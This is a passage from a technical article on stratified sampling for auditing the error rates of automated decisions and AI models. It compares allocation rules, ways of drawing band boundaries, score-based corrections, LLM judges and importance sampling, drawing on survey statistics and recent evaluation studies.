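where X_h measures the importance of the band and q lies between 0 and 1. S_h / p_h is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation relative to the average. If X_h is the number of errors in the band, then q = 1 gives Neyman allocation, and smaller values of q give less weight to the bands with the most errors.

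The next table shows the standard errors in percentage points for 1,000 reviews, without the finite population correction.

| Allocation | Reviews in A, B, C, D | Overall | Band A | Band B | Band C | Band D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 416, 288, 219, 77 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Power, q = 0.5 | 503, 266, 160, 71 | 0.383 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 475, 225, 165, 135 | 0.388 | 0.32 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
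| Half equal, half Neyman | 333, 269, 235, 164 | 0.388 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Power, q = 0 | 587, 237, 113, 64 | 0.405 | 0.29 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Equal | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 0.418 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The mixture of equal and Neyman allocation cuts the standard error in band D by almost a third and raises the overall standard error by only 3%. Power allocation takes reviews away from band D because it is designed for relative precision, and band A's estimate is by far the least precise relative to its tiny error rate. For an auditor who wants to estimate each band's rate to within a few percentage points, one of the mixtures is a better choice.

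Compromises also performed well in a much larger comparison. Chiodini, Manzi and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Sample Allocation Methods*, drew 1,000 samples of about 4,000 firms from a register of 86,447 Italian manufacturers in 226 strata and estimated the average number of employees. The table gives the root mean squared error as a percentage of the quantity estimated.

| Allocation | Overall | Worst stratum |
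|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 0.63% | 58% |
| Half equal, half Neyman | 0.69% | 16% |
| Power, q = 0.5 | 0.70% | 25% |
| Power, q = 0.3 | 0.79% | 15% |
| Equal | 1.79% | 40% |
| Proportional, at least one firm per stratum | 5.20% | 166% |

Neyman allocation left 11 strata with no firms. Giving every stratum three firms first and dividing the rest by Neyman's rule reduced the worst error to 25%, while the overall error rose only from 0.63% to 0.64%. Chiodini and colleagues could calculate the standard deviations from a full register, which an auditor does not have.

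When the inputs are rougher, a compromise allocation may lose no accuracy. Keto and Pahkinen (2017), in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, sampled 112 of 9,815 Finnish apartments for sale to estimate total asking prices in 14 districts. They computed the allocations from floor area, because the prices would be unknown in practice. The overall error was 5.9% with power allocation and 6.1% with Neyman allocation, and the average error per district was 17.6% and 18.4% respectively. Their estimator used a statistical model to share information between districts, so Neyman's proof does not apply to it. Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, likewise found a simple power allocation almost as good as the optimal design for estimators that combine information across areas. Molefe (2022) notes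 that the optimal designs can leave the smallest areas with no sample. Such a design would be useless to an auditor who needs to know about band D.

The auditor can also set the required precision directly. Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou (2012), in *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation*, limit the relative error in each stratum and overall, then use a computer to find the smallest sample that meets every limit. The calculation is short when the total is fixed, here at 1,000 reviews, and there is only one limit. Reducing the standard error in band D to 3 percentage points takes 234 reviews. Dividing the other 766 among A, B and C by Neyman's rule gives an overall standard error of 0.400 percentage points.

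### Several kinds of error at once

Each kind of mistake a model makes has its own standard deviation, S_h, in each band. Valliant and Gentle point out in *An Application Of Mathematical Programming To Sample Allocation* that an allocation can be efficient for some estimates and inefficient for others. Suppose 0.2% of the decisions in every band also disclose private information. All bands then have the same standard deviation for disclosures, so proportional allocation is best for estimating the disclosure rate. The Neyman allocation for ordinary errors would estimate that rate with 35% more variance than a simple random sample.

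One solution is to minimise a weighted sum of the variances. If kind k has weight a_k and standard deviation S_hk in band h, the sum has the same form as a single variance, so the same derivation gives

n_h proportional to W_h × √(sum over kinds of a_k S_hk²)

Dividing each variance by its smallest possible value puts common and rare errors on the same scale. In the example, this gives 551, 237, 158 and 54 reviews. The variance is then 8% above its minimum for ordinary errors and 11% above for disclosures.

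Bai, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Disaster Response via Cost-effective Unbiased Class Rate Estimation*, use a stricter rule. They estimate how common several classes, such as buildings with minor or major damage, are in a set of images. They split the images by model score only if no class of interest has a larger variance than under simple random sampling. In the example, the bands would fail this rule because of the disclosures. In a test on a standard set of photographs with two classes of interest, stratified sampling cut the variance by 41% to 54% for one class and by 22% to 44% for the other. With only one class to estimate, the cuts were 60% to 84% with the same kind of network.

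## Where should the boundaries between bands be drawn, and how many bands are needed?

The running example came with its four bands already drawn, but an auditor who has only a list of scores must decide where each band ends. This decision cannot bias the estimated error rate as long as the auditor makes it before seeing any reviews. It does affect precision, and some boundaries matter much more than others.

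### Dalenius's equations

Survey statisticians first solved a simpler problem, in which they sort the cases by the same variable, x, that they want to measure. Under Neyman allocation the variance is (sum of W_h S_h)² / n, so the best boundaries minimize the sum of W_h S_h.

Let b_h be the boundary between band h and band h+1, and let μ_h be the average of x in band h. Raising b_h slightly moves a few cases from band h+1 into band h. W_h S_h then rises in proportion to (S_h² + (b_h − μ_h)²) / S_h, and the product for band h+1 falls in proportion to the same expression for that band. At the best boundary the two changes cancel:

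(S_h² + (b_h − μ_h)²) / S_h = (S_(h+1)² + (b_h − μ_(h+1))²) / S_(h+1)

Tore Dalenius derived these equations in 1950, one for each boundary. They are hard to solve because the averages and standard deviations on both sides depend on the boundaries. *Computational methods for optimum stratification* (Er) reviews the approximations statisticians have used instead. Even an exact solution may not be the best one, because the equations can have two solutions, one with the smallest variance and one with the largest (Hedlin 2000, *A Procedure for Stratification by an Extended Ekman Rule*).

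### Equal steps on the square root of frequency

Dalenius and Joseph Hodges published the best-known approximation in 1959. They assumed that the bands are narrow enough for cases to be spread evenly within each one. The standard deviation of x in a band is then its width divided by √12, and the band share is the width times the frequency f_h, the density of cases there. So W_h S_h is proportional to f_h × width², which is the square of √f_h × width. The values of √f_h × width add up to about the same total wherever the boundaries lie, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Their rule is therefore to add up the square roots of the frequencies and place the boundaries at equal steps of the running total.

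Suppose an auditor has 99,800 cases with predicted errors from 0 to 0.5, where the predicted error is 1 minus the confidence score. The auditor divides this range into ten classes of width 0.05 and counts the cases in each.

| Predicted error | Cases | Square root | Running total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 62,500 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 14,400 | 120 | 370 | 2 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 8,100 | 90 | 460 | 3 |
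| 0.15 to 0.20 | 4,900 | 70 | 530 | 3 |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 3,600 | 60 | 590 | 3 |
| 0.25 to 0.30 | 2,500 | 50 | 640 | 4 |
| 0.30 to 0.35 | 1,600 | 40 | 680 | 4 |
| 0.35 to 0.40 | 900 | 30 | 710 | 4 |
| 0.40 to 0.45 | 900 | 30 | 740 | 4 |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 400 | 20 | 760 | 4 |

For four bands, equal steps would end at 190, 380, 570 and 760. The nearest running totals are 250, 370, 590 and 760, so the bands end at 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50.

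The boundaries depend on the width of the classes. With five classes of width 0.10, the lowest class accounts for half of the total, and the first two boundaries both fall at 0.10, which leaves only three bands. Suppose instead that classes of width 0.01 divide the lowest 62,500 cases into 40,000, 10,000, 6,400, 3,600 and 2,500, and that the other cases are spread evenly within their old classes. The boundaries then move to 0.03, 0.11 and 0.24. Hedlin points out that no theory gives the best number of classes. Using many is safer for automatically resolved cases, because most of them fall into the lowest class.

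A few extreme values can also leave many classes empty and increase the sample needed. Baillargeon and Rivest (2011), in *The construction of stratified designs in R with the package stratification*, divided 284 Swedish municipalities into five strata by the value of their real estate. Three municipalities had such high values that the top stratum covered 43 of the 50 classes, most of them empty. The design needed a sample of 41 to reach the target precision. When Baillargeon and Rivest set those three aside to be sampled with certainty, a total of 19 was enough.

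### A score only predicts the error

Dalenius and Hodges assumed that the auditor measures the variable used for sorting. An auditor of automatic decisions sorts by a score but measures whether each decision was wrong, which varies much more. In the lowest band of the ten-class example, the predicted errors have a standard deviation of about 0.014, while the right-or-wrong outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.156 if the scores are calibrated. In the highest band, the figures are 0.072 and 0.472. The rule therefore understates the variation in every band, by the largest factor where errors are rare.

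To see what boundaries can achieve, let e be a case's true chance of error. The average of e in band h is p_h, and the band's variance p_h(1 − p_h) splits into two parts:

S_h² = average of e(1 − e) + variance of e

The first part is the uncertainty about each case, which would remain even if the auditor knew every e exactly. Its average over all cases does not depend on where the boundaries lie. The second part measures how much the chance of error varies within a band, and narrower bands reduce it.

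In the ten-class example, if each case's e is the midpoint of its class, the variance of a single review from a simple random sample is 0.0690. The average of e(1 − e) accounts for 89% of that, and the variance of e for the other 11%. The four bands already remove 93% of the variance of e, so under proportional allocation even perfect boundaries could reduce the total only slightly further.

Neyman allocation lowers the variance by 25% with the same four bands, because the auditor can review a larger share of cases in some bands than in others. Good boundaries therefore also separate cases that should have different chances of review.

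### Searching for the best boundaries

Lavallée and Hidiroglou (1988) developed a method for business surveys, where a few firms are so large that the survey must include them all. The method fixes the precision and looks for the boundaries that achieve it with the smallest sample. It starts from arbitrary boundaries and adjusts them until they no longer move. According to Er's review, other statisticians found that the result could depend on the starting boundaries, and that the calculation sometimes did not converge when there were many strata. Kozak's simpler method from 2004 shifts one boundary at random and keeps the change if the required sample shrinks. In Er's own comparison on 16 populations, Kozak's method was often more precise than Lavallée and Hidiroglou's.

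These methods still treat the sorting variable as if it were the measured one. Baillargeon and Rivest warn that this can make a survey look more precise than it will be. Rivest's extension of the Lavallée-Hidiroglou method instead uses the mean and variance expected for the measured variable in each band, given the sorting variable. Baillargeon and Rivest's R package offers the extension for linear and log-linear relationships between the two variables.

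Rivest's idea is easy to apply to right-or-wrong outcomes. If the scores are calibrated, a band's expected error rate is its average predicted error p_h, and its expected variance is p_h(1 − p_h). The auditor can therefore calculate the sum of W_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)) for any set of boundaries before reviewing any cases. With ten classes there are only 84 ways to place three boundaries, so a computer can try them all.

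The next table compares the results under Neyman allocation. It includes Ekman's rule, also from 1959, which multiplies each band's width by its number of cases and makes the products as equal as possible across bands. It also includes k-means, a clustering method that groups cases to minimize the total squared distance between each case's predicted error and the average for its band.

| Choice of boundaries | Bands end at | Variance compared with the best four bands |
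|---|---|---|
| Trying all 84 combinations | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 | |
| Dalenius and Hodges | 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.03% higher |
| Ekman | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.1% higher |
| k-means | 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.1% higher |
| No boundary at 0.05 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.50 | 3.6% higher |
| Every class a band | ten bands | 0.8% lower |
| No boundaries | 0.50 | 34% higher |

The four methods place the upper boundaries differently, but this hardly affects the variance. Hedlin observes that in surveys generally, the variance is usually flat near its minimum, so small deviations from the best boundaries have a negligible effect. Only the boundary at 0.05 needs to be chosen carefully here.

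Larger differences occur in other data. Winkler, in *Strata Boundary Determination*, compared the rules on 1,106 records with three very skewed variables. The Dalenius-Hodges rule gave a less precise estimate than Ekman's in seven of eight designs. Those designs sampled only 14 to 19 records, several of them with certainty, so they are a poor guide to an audit of 1,000 cases. But Winkler attributed the result mainly to cases being spread unevenly within the strata, and that explanation applies to confidence scores too.

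### Boundaries for proportional and Neyman allocation

Fogliato and colleagues proved that, under proportional allocation, applying k-means to each case's true chance of a correct decision gives the smallest expected variance. The variance is the sum of the W_h S_h², divided by n. Each S_h² has a part that comes from e(1 − e), whose contribution to the sum is the same wherever the boundaries are drawn, and a part that is the variance of e within the band, which k-means minimises across the bands. The auditor does not know the true chances and has to use predictions instead. In tests on image classifiers, Fogliato and colleagues found that grouping images by predicted correctness generally worked better than grouping them by visual features.

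The same boundaries can be a bad choice for Neyman allocation. The next table shows the effect of merging some of the bands in the running example. Each column compares the variance with that of the original four bands under the same allocation.

| Bands | Neyman allocation | Proportional allocation |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C+D | 2% higher | 2.4% higher |
| A, B+C, D | 7% higher | 2.1% higher |
| A+B, C, D | 15% higher | 0.4% higher |
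| A, B+C+D | 14% higher | 7% higher |
| A+B+C+D | 74% higher | 11% higher |

An auditor who wanted three bands and used k-means would merge A and B, because their error rates of 0.5% and 3% are only 2.5 percentage points apart. Of the three possible merges of neighboring bands, this is the best for proportional allocation and the worst for Neyman allocation. In the original design, a case in B is 2.4 times as likely to be reviewed as a case in A, and merging the bands makes them equally likely. Merging C and D loses much less precision, even though their error rates are 18 percentage points apart, because a case in D is only 1.4 times as likely to be reviewed as one in C and because band D is small.

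When errors are rare, S_h is roughly the square root of p_h, so the ratio between two error rates matters more for Neyman allocation than the difference. An auditor who can use only a few bands should put the boundaries among the most confident cases. In the running example, a single boundary between A and the rest achieves about four fifths of the variance reduction from all three boundaries, while a single boundary between D and the rest achieves only about a third.

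Gunning and Horgan, in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2004), proposed setting each boundary at the same multiple of the one before. On four skewed populations, this was more precise than the Dalenius-Hodges rule in 8 of 12 comparisons. However, the boundaries depend on the smallest value, and the method fails if that value is zero. For predicted errors from 0.1% to 30%, four bands would have boundaries at 0.4%, 1.7% and 7.2%. If the smallest predicted error were 0.01%, the boundaries would drop to 0.07%, 0.5% and 4.1%, even if no other case changed. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the lowest boundary by hand.

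### Equal counts and equal widths

Many studies of machine-learning models use a simpler rule, putting the same number of cases in each band. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this with the confidence of a language model that grades other models' answers. With equal-sized bands, equal and proportional allocation are the same.

Bands with equal counts work poorly for automatic decisions if most cases have very high scores. In the running example, if there were four bands of 25,000, two would lie entirely within A, as would most of a third band. The last band would hold all of C and D and most of B. If error rates are constant within each original band, the variance under Neyman allocation is 17% higher than with the original bands. With four bands of equal width, it is about 29% higher, because roughly 93% of the cases fall into the top band.

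Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a compromise. They have a smaller model answer each test question ten times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions with no disagreement form one band, and the rest are divided into four bands of equal size. In the running example, the auditor can similarly keep A whole and divide the other 30,000 cases into three equal bands. Two of these split B, and the third contains C and D. The variance is only 2% higher than with the original four bands.

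It is also practical to give the most common score its own band, because models often give thousands of cases the same score. Splitting such a group at random would not be useful, since the two resulting bands would have the same expected error rate.

Kumar and Raj compared seven ways of drawing boundaries on classifier scores, and no method was best in every case. They tried equal counts, equal widths, k-means, a second clustering method, the Dalenius-Hodges rule, a cube-root variant of that rule, and an older rule based on weighted averages. The cube-root variant was designed for a sorting variable that only predicts the measured one, but it performed much like the original Dalenius-Hodges rule.

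On a large collection of news articles, equal widths were generally best under proportional allocation and reduced the variance by 40% to 45% in some cases. The rule based on weighted averages reduced it by about 10%. On a second dataset, epsilon, equal counts were slightly ahead under proportional allocation and clearly ahead when Kumar and Raj estimated the S_h from a first round of reviews, where they reduced the variance by 30% to 35%. Equal widths were the worst choice there. With the same number of reviews in every band, every method except equal counts made the estimate on epsilon less precise than a simple random sample would.

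The kind of score may explain part of this. The news classifier gave probabilities, but the epsilon classifier gave scores with no fixed scale, so dividing them into bands of equal width had no particular meaning. An auditor can still rank cases by such scores, but needs past reviews to learn the error rate at each score.

### Sorting by more than the score

The confidence score may not be the best guide to errors. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues studied three language models that judged how relevant documents were to search queries, and tested what best predicted whether a judgment agreed with a human's. On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, the judgment itself scored 0.21 to 0.62, depending on the model and document collection, while the probability the model assigned to it scored only 0.03 to 0.26. The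 models made most of their mistakes when they gave particular answers, whatever their confidence.

Merlo and colleagues then counted how many human judgments they needed to estimate the average disagreement to within 0.05 on the grading scale. For one model and collection, a simple random sample needed 824. Two bands based on the model's answer reduced this to 302, and six bands based on the answer and its probability reduced it to 115. The last figure may be somewhat too low, because the procedure stops when the estimated margin of error is small enough, and a band with few reviews and no disagreements can make that estimate too small.

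An auditor of automatic decisions could also define bands by the type of decision. For instance, if a model often assigns one industry code wrongly, the cases with that code could form their own band, even if their confidence scores are high.

### How many bands?

If the auditor could sort cases by the measured variable itself, more bands would always help. Winkler notes that, for a fixed sample size, the best design in that case has only two observations in each stratum that is not fully sampled. With a score that predicts errors, increasing the number of bands soon adds little benefit. In the ten-class example, using all ten classes as bands instead of the best four lowers the variance by 0.8%.

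In the running example, the reduction in variance depends on which band the auditor splits. If the scores could split A into halves with error rates of 0.2% and 0.8%, the variance under Neyman allocation would fall by 4%. Splitting D into halves with error rates of 20% and 40% would lower it by only 0.4%.

In experiments, a handful of bands has usually been enough. Kumar and Raj tried between two and ten, and found that the variance changed little beyond a certain number. When they estimated the S_h from a first round of ten reviews per band, six or seven bands tended to work best, especially in small audits. Each additional band used ten reviews that they could otherwise have allocated by Neyman's rule.

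Merlo and colleagues also found that more bands did not always help. For one of their models, five bands required 818 human judgments on average, seven required 879 and eight required 839. They attribute such increases to the need for at least one judgment from every band, but going from five bands to seven would add only two required judgments. The difference of 61 is more likely due to chance, since each figure is an average of only ten runs.

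Fogliato and colleagues, who used ten bands in all their experiments, advise forming as many as possible. That advice suits proportional allocation when the bands are large and each gets a reasonable number of reviews, but it fails when there are too few reviews. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu and colleagues divided each of four groups of tasks into ten bands by score, so an audit of 100 labels had to cover 40 bands. Thirty bands received only two labels each. Halving the number of bands lowered the mean squared error by about 3%.

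Two reviews per band also give almost no information about where errors occur. At the running example's overall error rate of 2.51%, both reviewed decisions would be correct 95% of the time. An auditor who plans to learn the S_h from the reviews therefore needs fewer and larger bands than one who can predict them from the scores. For 1,000 reviews in the running example, the three bands A, B and C+D would be a sensible start, since a fourth band lowers the variance by only 2%. Another boundary would help most inside A, but only if the scores still distinguish better from worse decisions above 0.995.

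## How much does Neyman allocation gain over simpler uses of the scores?

In the running example, proportional allocation needs 1,559 reviews and a simple random sample needs 1,738 to match the precision that Neyman allocation achieves with 1,000. But this result requires the auditor to know the error rates, which are invented for the example. Several research groups have measured the gains on real models by taking data that people have fully labelled, hiding the labels, and simulating many audits that each reveal only a sample. The results range from a tenfold saving to a clear loss. In most of them, sorting the cases into bands helps more than dividing the reviews unequally among the bands.

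### What the bands save by themselves

Fogliato and colleagues estimated how accurately CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classifies the images in a large set of public tasks. They sorted the images into ten bands by the predicted chance that CLIP's answer was right, taking this prediction either from CLIP itself or from a larger, more accurate version of it. Proportional allocation never did worse than a simple random sample. Sampling by band was no more efficient than a simple random sample on one collection of images, Dmlab Frames, but it was about five times as efficient on photographs of cars and about ten times as efficient on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At ten times the efficiency, 100 labels give as precise an estimate as 1,000 from a simple random sample.

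Few auditors should expect a tenfold gain from bands alone. Under proportional allocation, the ratio of the estimate's variance to that of a simple random sample equals the share of the outcomes' variance that remains within the bands. A tenfold gain therefore requires bands that account for 90% of the variance, and the four bands in the running example account for only 10%. Bands based on a stronger model's confidence in the weaker model's answers can come close if the stronger model often gets the right answer itself, because its low confidence then usually indicates an error. An organisation that already uses the best model it can get doesn't have that option.

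In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu and colleagues ran similar simulations in October 2026 on human evaluations of language models. Their main data were answers from 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions. People had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and an automatic checker had scored them all. They also used three datasets of human preferences between pairs of responses, scored by two language models. They divided the cases into ten bands, or ten within each natural group, and usually revealed a quarter of the labels.

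For most of the 19 systems, a simple random sample had 1.5 to 3 times the mean squared error of a proportional sample from the bands. On the preference data, sampling without score bands had 1.07 to 1.62 times the error of sampling with them. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the cases, the gain almost disappeared, so it came from the information in the scores and not from the banding procedure.

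### Why equal allocation can win or lose

Choi and colleagues also compared allocations in their simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. They started with five bands of equal width and merged neighbours until every band had at least 25 answers. The table shows the root mean squared error with 200 labels. The error for a simple random sample follows from the model's accuracy of 80.54%.

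| Design | Root mean squared error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 4.56 |
| Simple random sample | about 2.8 |
| Proportional allocation | 2.46 |
| Neyman allocation with known S_h | 2.41 |

Equal allocation had 3.4 times the mean squared error of proportional allocation here, but in the running example its variance is 21% lower. The results differ because, with K bands, each band contributes K × W_h times as much variance under equal allocation as under proportional allocation. Equal allocation is therefore worse for bands that hold more than 1/K of the cases and better for smaller ones.

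In the running example, only band A is that large, and it accounts for 16% of the variance under proportional allocation, so the decrease in variance from the other three bands outweighs the increase from A.

GPT-5.5 got about one answer in five wrong, and most of its answers fell into a few large bands. If the four bands kept their shares but had error rates of 15%, 25%, 40% and 55%, the overall rate would be 19.8%. Band A would then account for 59% of the variance under proportional allocation, and the total variance would be 90% higher under equal allocation. Equal allocation is therefore reasonable only if the largest bands contain very few errors, and an auditor who isn't sure of that is safer with proportional allocation.

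### What unequal allocation adds

On GPT-5.5's answers, Neyman allocation lowered the mean squared error by only 4% compared with proportional allocation, even though Choi and colleagues used the answer key to calculate each S_h. An auditor without the key could hardly do better with the same bands. In the modified example with error rates from 15% to 55%, the reduction is 1.4%, compared with 36% in the original. Results for a model that is wrong a fifth of the time are therefore a poor guide to an audit where errors are rare.

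Liu and colleagues tested score-based allocation, which an auditor can use before reviewing anything. They calculated each S_h from the automatic scores and compared the resulting allocation with proportional allocation, using the same bands and number of labels. Score-based allocation lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. Across all 19 systems, the median reduction was about 5%, but the mean was about 2% because two large increases offset most of the gains.

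The system with the largest reduction had no variation in five of its ten bands, so moving labels out of them barely reduced precision. For the system with the largest increase, the scores suggested that the most confident band had almost no errors, so it got five labels instead of 25.

These percentages are also somewhat larger than they would be with a small sample. When the sample includes a quarter of the cases, the finite population correction removes a substantial part of the variance, which makes the differences between allocations larger in relative terms. In an audit that reviews a tiny fraction of the cases, dividing the labels the same way would change the variance by about three quarters as much, ranging from a 37% reduction to a 54% increase.

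On the preference data, the changes were smaller, ranging from a 7.1% reduction to a 3.9% increase. Liu and colleagues calculated that the best possible allocation would have given an 11.1% reduction where score-based allocation gave 7.1%, so score-based allocation achieved about two thirds of the possible gain. The 7.1% reduction fell to 2.6% when only 5% of the cases were labelled instead of a quarter.

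Fogliato and colleagues had also found mixed results. When they computed the S_h from uncalibrated predictions, Neyman allocation was sometimes less precise than a simple random sample. With calibrated predictions from the larger model, it was always at least as precise. They looked more closely at three datasets, and Neyman allocation improved on proportional allocation in one, the photographs of cars, where proportional allocation had used many labels on confident answers that were nearly all correct. On Dmlab Frames, correct and incorrect answers had much the same scores, so the two allocations were almost identical.

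### Choosing the best system

When an organisation audits several models to decide which to keep, score-based allocation can make the decision worse even if it improves most of the individual estimates. Liu and colleagues found this by estimating the quality of all 19 systems from equally large samples and checking how often the system with the highest estimate was not the best.

| Labels per system | Wrong choice, proportional allocation | Wrong choice, score-based allocation |
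|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.10% | 14.21% |
| 250 | 0.93% | 2.79% |
| 350 | 0.16% | 0.74% |

A choice between two systems depends on the difference between their estimates:

variance of the difference = variance of estimate 1 + variance of estimate 2 − 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive when the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together, and these shared errors cancel in the difference. In these simulations, the covariance was positive because the systems' samples had many questions in common. Score-based allocation reduced the covariance, and that reduction accounted for about 80% of the increase in the variance of an average difference.

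But picking the best system depends mostly on comparing a few close rivals. When the best system was compared with its two nearest competitors, the increase came mainly from less precise individual estimates. Improving 13 of the 19 estimates helps little if the leading systems are among the other six. When Liu and colleagues sampled questions independently for each system, score-based allocation ordered the average pair slightly better than proportional allocation did, but it still picked the best system less often.

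### Correcting the estimate with the scores

Allocation uses the scores before the reviews. The auditor can also use them afterwards, to allow for a sample that happens to contain unusually easy or difficult cases. If every case has a predicted error, the difference estimator is

estimated error rate = average predicted error over all cases + sum over bands of W_h × (average of outcome minus predicted error among the reviewed cases in band h)

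If the reviewed cases have higher predicted errors than the band as a whole, the formula lowers the estimate. The estimate stays unbiased even when the predictions are bad, because the second term removes their average error. Fogliato and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference, a more recent method from machine learning, is the same estimator when used to estimate an average.

The variance formula also stays the same, except that S_h is now the standard deviation of the remaining error, the outcome minus the prediction. The correction can therefore improve on banding only if predictions differ within a band. If all cases in a band have the same predicted error, subtracting it does not change the standard deviation.

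Correction and banding are therefore largely substitutes. Suppose the auditor in the running example draws a simple random sample and corrects the estimate, using the true error rate of each case's band as the prediction. The variance is then the sum of the W_h S_h² divided by n, the same as under proportional allocation. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that correcting a simple random sample with calibrated predictions gained about as much as proportional sampling from bands. They recommend the correction to anyone who has already collected a simple random sample. With uncalibrated predictions, the correction sometimes made the estimate much less precise.

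Knowing every case's true chance of error would add little to the four bands. Suppose these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1% in band A, 1% to 5% in B, 6% to 18% in C and 20% to 40% in D. An auditor who knew them all could lower the variance under Neyman allocation by only 0.6% with the correction. Almost all the variance comes from uncertainty about whether each decision is wrong, which remains even when its chance of error is known.

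Liu and colleagues measured the overlap by applying several kinds of correction to the preference data with different numbers of bands. The table gives the mean squared error after correction as a multiple of the uncorrected error, for the same bands and labels.

| Bands per group | Mean squared error after correction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 to 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.99 to 1.09 |

With ten bands, even the best linear correction, which can be calculated only with all the labels, reduced the error by just 1.00% to 5.27% across the preference data and the 19 systems. Corrections whose strength was estimated from the sample did less well. The effect of a simple version with one strength for each group ranged from a 3% reduction in error to a 1% increase.

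*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines bands, correction and allocation in a method called StratPPI. Within each band, StratPPI multiplies the prediction by a weight estimated from the labels, so a poor predictor has little influence. It calculates the allocation from the scores, using the expected spread of the remaining error.

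Tests of StratPPI used ten bands on document summaries, question answering and galaxy images. Correction without bands made the confidence interval up to about 10%, 20% and 25% narrower, respectively, than human labels alone, and StratPPI made it up to about 20%, 30% and 35% narrower. The score-based allocation accounted for about 10 percentage points of the narrowing on the galaxy images and helped less on the other two tasks.

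These comparisons do not include a plain average of human labels from the same bands, so they cannot show how much of the improvement depended on the correction. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that a small part did.

### Allocating by the remaining error

An auditor who plans to correct the estimate should allocate reviews to suit the corrected estimate. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives the rule for randomised trials in which a language model scores every essay and people score only some of them. Neyman's formula still applies, with the standard deviation of the remaining error in place of S_h. The auditor then reviews the largest share of cases in the bands where the model's scores are least consistent with human scores, even if the human scores vary more in other bands.

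For predictions that are probabilities, the change is negligible, since the remaining error varies almost as much as the outcome. The change matters more when a second model separately labels each decision right or wrong. If this second model agrees with the reviewers on 90% of the decisions in band D and errs equally often in both directions, the standard deviation in D falls from 0.458 to 0.316. Band D then gets 55 of 1,000 reviews instead of 77, and the variance of the overall estimate falls by 5%.

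The same checker could reduce precision in band A. If it caught every error there but also raised false alarms on 2% of the decisions, the standard deviation would double from 0.07 to 0.14, because false alarms would far outnumber real errors. The adjustable weight in StratPPI protects against this if the auditor has enough reviews to estimate the weight.

Mozer and colleagues simulated 810 scenarios, each with 1,000 documents in four strata. Stratifying helped when the model's average error differed between strata, for example when it scored some kinds of essay too generously and others too harshly. Neyman allocation helped when the spread of the errors differed, especially when few documents had human scores. When neither differed, the more elaborate designs performed almost as well as the simpler ones. But the simulated auditor knew the true spreads, so these gains are the most that the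 allocation could achieve.

### Letting a second model judge the decisions

If a checker gives verdicts on every case, the auditor could use human reviews only to measure how reliable the checker is. Let s be the fraction of right decisions that the checker accepts, a the fraction of wrong decisions that it accepts, and q the fraction of all decisions that it accepts. Then

accuracy = (q − a) / (s − a)

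Choi and colleagues worked out when this method takes fewer human labels than a simple random sample. They had each of eight models judge the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs on each of two benchmarks. The method needed fewer labels for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on the other benchmark, which has questions with images. In the best case, GPT-5.5 judged a much weaker model, and a simple random sample would have needed 1.45 times as many labels. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, yet the method needed about four times as many labels as a simple random sample. A judge that accepts nearly every answer is usually right about a model that rarely errs, but its verdicts do little to help locate the errors.

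A checker must be more accurate when errors are rare. In the running example, a checker that accepts 30% of the wrong decisions and rejects 1% of the right ones would require about as many human labels as a simple random sample. If it rejected 5% of the right ones, the auditor would need about five times as many. These figures also assume that the auditor can obtain decisions known to be right or wrong at no extra cost, which is unrealistic when only one decision in 40 is wrong.

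### A sampling rate for every case

Banding treats all cases in a band alike, although a decision with a score of 0.71 is probably less reliable than one with 0.84. An alternative is to give each case its own chance of review. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube does this to estimate what share of its videos break its rules. Violations are so rare that a simple random sample often contains no examples of the less common kinds. YouTube therefore uses a classifier's score to estimate each video's chance of breaking the rules, and samples videos in proportion to the square root of that chance.

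To correct for the unequal sampling, the estimate gives a violation less weight if its video was more likely to be sampled, for the same reason that a review in band D gets less weight than one in band A. This is called importance sampling. If the aim is to estimate the share of views that go to violating videos, the sampling rate is also proportional to the number of views. An auditor of invoices could similarly make the rate proportional to the amount at stake.

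The square root comes from the same calculation as Neyman's rule. Suppose each band is so narrow that all its cases have the same chance of error e. Neyman allocation reviews a fraction n_h/N_h of the band that is proportional to S_h, so

sampling rate of a case ∝ √(e(1 − e))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". When errors are rare, this is almost the same as √e, the rule at YouTube. Case-level sampling is thus Neyman allocation with very narrow bands.

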